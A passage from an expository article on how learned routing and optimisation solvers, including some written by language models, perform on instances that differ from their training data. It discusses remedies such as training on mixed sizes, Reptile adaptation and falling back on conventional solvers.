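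They also suspect that graph networks rely on local structure. To test this, they trained one network to find the extra junctions of a Steiner tree on maps, where distances obey geometry, and another to do the same on graphs without that geometry. The first learned quickly, but the second made no progress. The second network failed to fit its training problem, which a test set matched to the training instances would also have revealed.

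We cannot tell from the results how much each cause contributes, because the study has no test set drawn from the training generators. The 77% also combines runs that found long tours with runs that found no tour within the hour. For facility location, three learned branching rules all score 55.35% on the hard set, most likely because the solver used up its hour before branching could matter, so the score is weak evidence of how good the rules are. For scheduling, by contrast, the neural methods score much better on the hard set than on the easy one.

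Another limitation is that many of the networks were tested as published, without retraining. One routing network, for example, had trained on 1,000 cities. The scores reflect what a user gets by downloading a network, and a company could do better by training on its own kind of instance. Even so, the networks helped in some cases. Using a network to supply the starting tour for a simple improvement heuristic cut the average gap on the easy travelling salesman set from 20.1% to 4.2%. The branching network of Gasse and colleagues cut SCIP's gap on easy facility location from 6.5% to 3.2%, on instances with 25 times as many depot–customer pairs as the largest in their own paper.

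The programs in the last column were also tested on instances that differed from those used to develop them. The language model o4-mini (2025) revised its programs over 64 rounds, using small validation instances and five-minute runs. The vehicle routing instances used for validation had at most 500 customers, while those in the hard test had 3,000 to 30,000. *FrontierOR* (2026) tested twelve models, some newer, on writing programs for large problems. Among valid solutions, average quality across all tasks was close to Gurobi's, and Kimi K3 did best, with a mean advantage over Gurobi of 0.167 on the hard tasks. But these averages exclude runs that produced no valid solution, which were common enough that *FrontierOR* calls feasibility an important bottleneck. Users therefore have to plan for such failures, even though the programs can be very good when they work.

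### Different kinds of instance

A test set that differs from the training instances often differs in several ways at once. TSPLIB, a public library of travelling salesman instances, varies in both size and layout. On 15 of its instances, the best heuristic written by a language model in *SimpleEvol* (2026) gave tours that were on average 10.26% longer than optimal. A heuristic from the rival system FunSearch was the best of four on a map of 51 cities, where its tour was 7.3% longer than optimal, but its tours were 33% longer than optimal on maps of 299 and 417 cities. Size, layout or both could explain the larger gap.

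Recent papers separate the factors in different ways:

- *Evolving Neural Solvers for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) trains on two-objective tours of 100 cities. It tests larger maps from the same generator, then benchmark maps of 100 cities from another distribution, then benchmark maps that are also larger. With both shifts at once, its solver stayed within 0.2% of the best neural method. The comparison between neural methods does not show how far all of them fell behind conventional ones.
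- *MixRoute* (2026) holds the size at 100 and tests 12 categories of change on three routing problems, using at least 54 test sets of 128 instances. A failure there cannot come from size.
- *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) studies the orienteering problem, which is to collect the most reward within a travel budget. From a public library it takes only the instances whose rewards follow a rule close to the one used in training. This tests new maps and budgets without a change in the rewards, though the result then does not cover other reward rules.

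Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025), in *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, argue that a policy should be judged first on how well it fits its training distribution, rather than on its robustness to every shift, because no solver can do well on all instances of an NP-hard problem. They also think the usual random maps contain too little structure to learn, whereas a real carrier returns to the same customers in changing combinations.

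They therefore generated one large base map per experiment, with 200, 500 or 10,000 customers, and drew training and test instances of 100 customers each from it. Two instances share 50 customers on average when the base has 200, and one when it has 10,000. This matched test is close to the delivery company's situation.

Thyssens and colleagues report that training this way narrows the gap to conventional solvers and sometimes closes it, but the evidence is mixed. They trained three neural methods on the base map and on freshly generated maps, and training on the base map gave better results in 13 of 24 comparisons across eight test sets. On vehicle routing, neural methods beat the conventional solver HGS on one of seven test sets, where they found routes up to 4.2% shorter. That is surprising, because conventional solvers get very close to the optimum with 100 customers, and LKH-3, a second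 conventional solver, agreed with HGS to within 0.6%. A difference in how the solvers handled the instances could explain the result at least as well as a real advantage for the neural methods.

### Learned optimisers on unseen tasks

The same questions arise when the "instance" is the training of a neural network. An optimiser such as Adam uses a fixed formula to turn the gradient of the error into a change in the network's weights. A *learned optimiser* replaces the formula with a small neural network. Researchers fit this network by *meta-training*: they use it to train many other networks and adjust it so that their errors fall faster. The distribution of instances is then a distribution of training tasks, each a combination of data, network and training length.

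*Celo2* (2026) reports that VeLO, a learned optimiser from 2022, was meta-trained on many varied tasks, including some on the image dataset ImageNet, in runs of up to 200,000 steps. A good result on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that VeLO works on unseen tasks.

*Celo* (2025) uses much less computation for meta-training and tests the optimiser on tasks outside the meta-training set. For a fair comparison, it also meta-trains VeLO's design from scratch under the same conditions, and that design performed worse. One of Celo's measures against distribution shift is to vary the parametrisation of each task at random, for the whole network, for each layer or for each weight, so that the optimiser has to handle updates of many different sizes. This addresses the same sensitivity to scale that made the routing network fail when every coordinate was ten times larger.

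*Celo2* meta-trains only on small networks that classify small images, then tests on ImageNet for 50,000 steps. ImageNet is a shifted test for this optimiser, because the run is 25 times longer than any in meta-training and the task is 30,000 times larger. The paper reports strong final performance. However, scale and training length changed together, so a failure would have been hard to trace to either one. The task was still image classification, so a claim about language models, for example, would need a separate test.

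### Training on several sizes

The simplest remedy is to train on more kinds of instance. Joshi and colleagues compared a network trained on 20 to 50 cities with one trained only on 50. Mixing sizes helped slightly on small maps but not on maps with more than 50 cities. Only the network trained on 100 cities beat furthest insertion on 200-city maps, and it did poorly on very small ones. Mixed training covers the range of sizes it includes, so it works best when the company knows that its days will have between 80 and 200 stops. The company can then use validation on harder instances, described earlier, to pick the candidate that performs best at the upper end of that range.

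### Adapting to the new instances

Manchanda and colleagues doubt that one network can suit every distribution. They prepare a network so that it adapts quickly, using a known method called Reptile:

1. Pick one of the training distributions at random and copy the network.
2. Train the copy for several steps on instances from that distribution.
3. Move the original network's weights part of the way towards the copy's. The fraction starts near 1 and shrinks towards 0, so that early rounds specialise and later ones settle on weights that suit all the distributions.
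4. Repeat with another distribution.

When a new distribution appears, they train the network for 50 more steps on 3,000 instances from it, which takes two to six minutes. The table gives the average percentage by which the tours exceed the optimum. The networks for the first two columns trained on instances with 10 to 50 cities, and those for the last two on instances with one, two and five clusters.

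| | 100 cities | 150 cities | 3 clusters | 8 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed training | 8.7 | 14.4 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Mixed training, then 50 steps | 7.3 | 10.9 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Reptile | 7.1 | 12.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Reptile, then 50 steps | 5.6 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Trained on the new distribution | 6.0 | 12.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Insertion heuristic | 7.5 | 8.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

Reptile was better than mixed training in every column of the table, both before and after the extra steps. It even beat the network trained on the new distribution, but every network was trained for only 24 hours, which is probably too little for 150 cities. At that size, the best method in the table was the insertion heuristic, which involves no learning.

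Adaptation needs instances from the new distribution, which engineers must keep separate from the shifted test set. On CVRPLib, Manchanda and colleagues adapted the network on about a tenth of the instances in each family, tested it on the rest, and averaged over five random splits. On TSPLIB, whose instances have no common distribution, they adapted to each test instance separately for 20 seconds to a minute. This is fair because the network trains on the lengths of its own tours and uses no known solutions, but the adaptation time counts as solving time. Reptile had the lowest average in all three TSPLIB size groups and in four of the five CVRPLib families. In the largest CVRPLib family, the gain over an ordinary network was small, 11.9% against 12.4%.

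A company that opens a depot in a new city would need about eight years to record 3,000 days. It could instead adapt the policy on artificial days built from the first few months of addresses, then test it on the days that follow.

### Falling back on a conventional solver

The last remedy is to use the learned policy only where it works. If both methods take seconds, the company doesn't need to predict which will do better. It can run the policy and its current program every morning and keep the shorter route, as in a small algorithm portfolio. With an exact solver, giving the learned rule and the default rule equal shares of one processor takes at most about twice as long as running the faster one alone. On independent set problems, this would have avoided the worst losses of Gasse and colleagues' network.

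When there is time to run only one method, it is safer to choose by measuring where the learned policy starts to lose to the alternative than by judging whether an instance resembles the training set. Resemblance is a poor guide to how well the policy will do. In the first table from Manchanda and colleagues, the network trained on evenly spread cities did almost as well on cities in six clusters as on evenly spread cities, but its tours were 32% too long with three clusters.

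Suppose the ordinary and enlarged validation days give the same averages as the company's two test sets. The policy is half a point better than the current program at 120 stops and 3.5 points worse at 180. If the difference changes at a constant rate between those sizes, the two methods are level at about 128 stops, and the company should use the current program above that. An engineer who relied on the look of the data might have set the limit at 150. The engineers should measure a few sizes in between instead of assuming a constant rate, then test the complete rule, including the switch, on both test sets.

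Such a rule protects only against shifts in the features it measures. If the city closes a bridge, the policy's routes get longer but the number of stops stays the same. The company can detect this by also running the current program on one day in ten and comparing the two routes.

A fallback also helps only if the alternative solver is good, and on some instances that solver is so much better that there is no reason to run the learned policy first. Feng and colleagues ran fast versions of LKH-3 and three neural methods on travelling salesman instances from TSPLIB. On a map of 18,512 cities, LKH-3 took 5 seconds to find a tour within 1.2% of the best known length, while the best neural method took 41 seconds to come within 5.6%.
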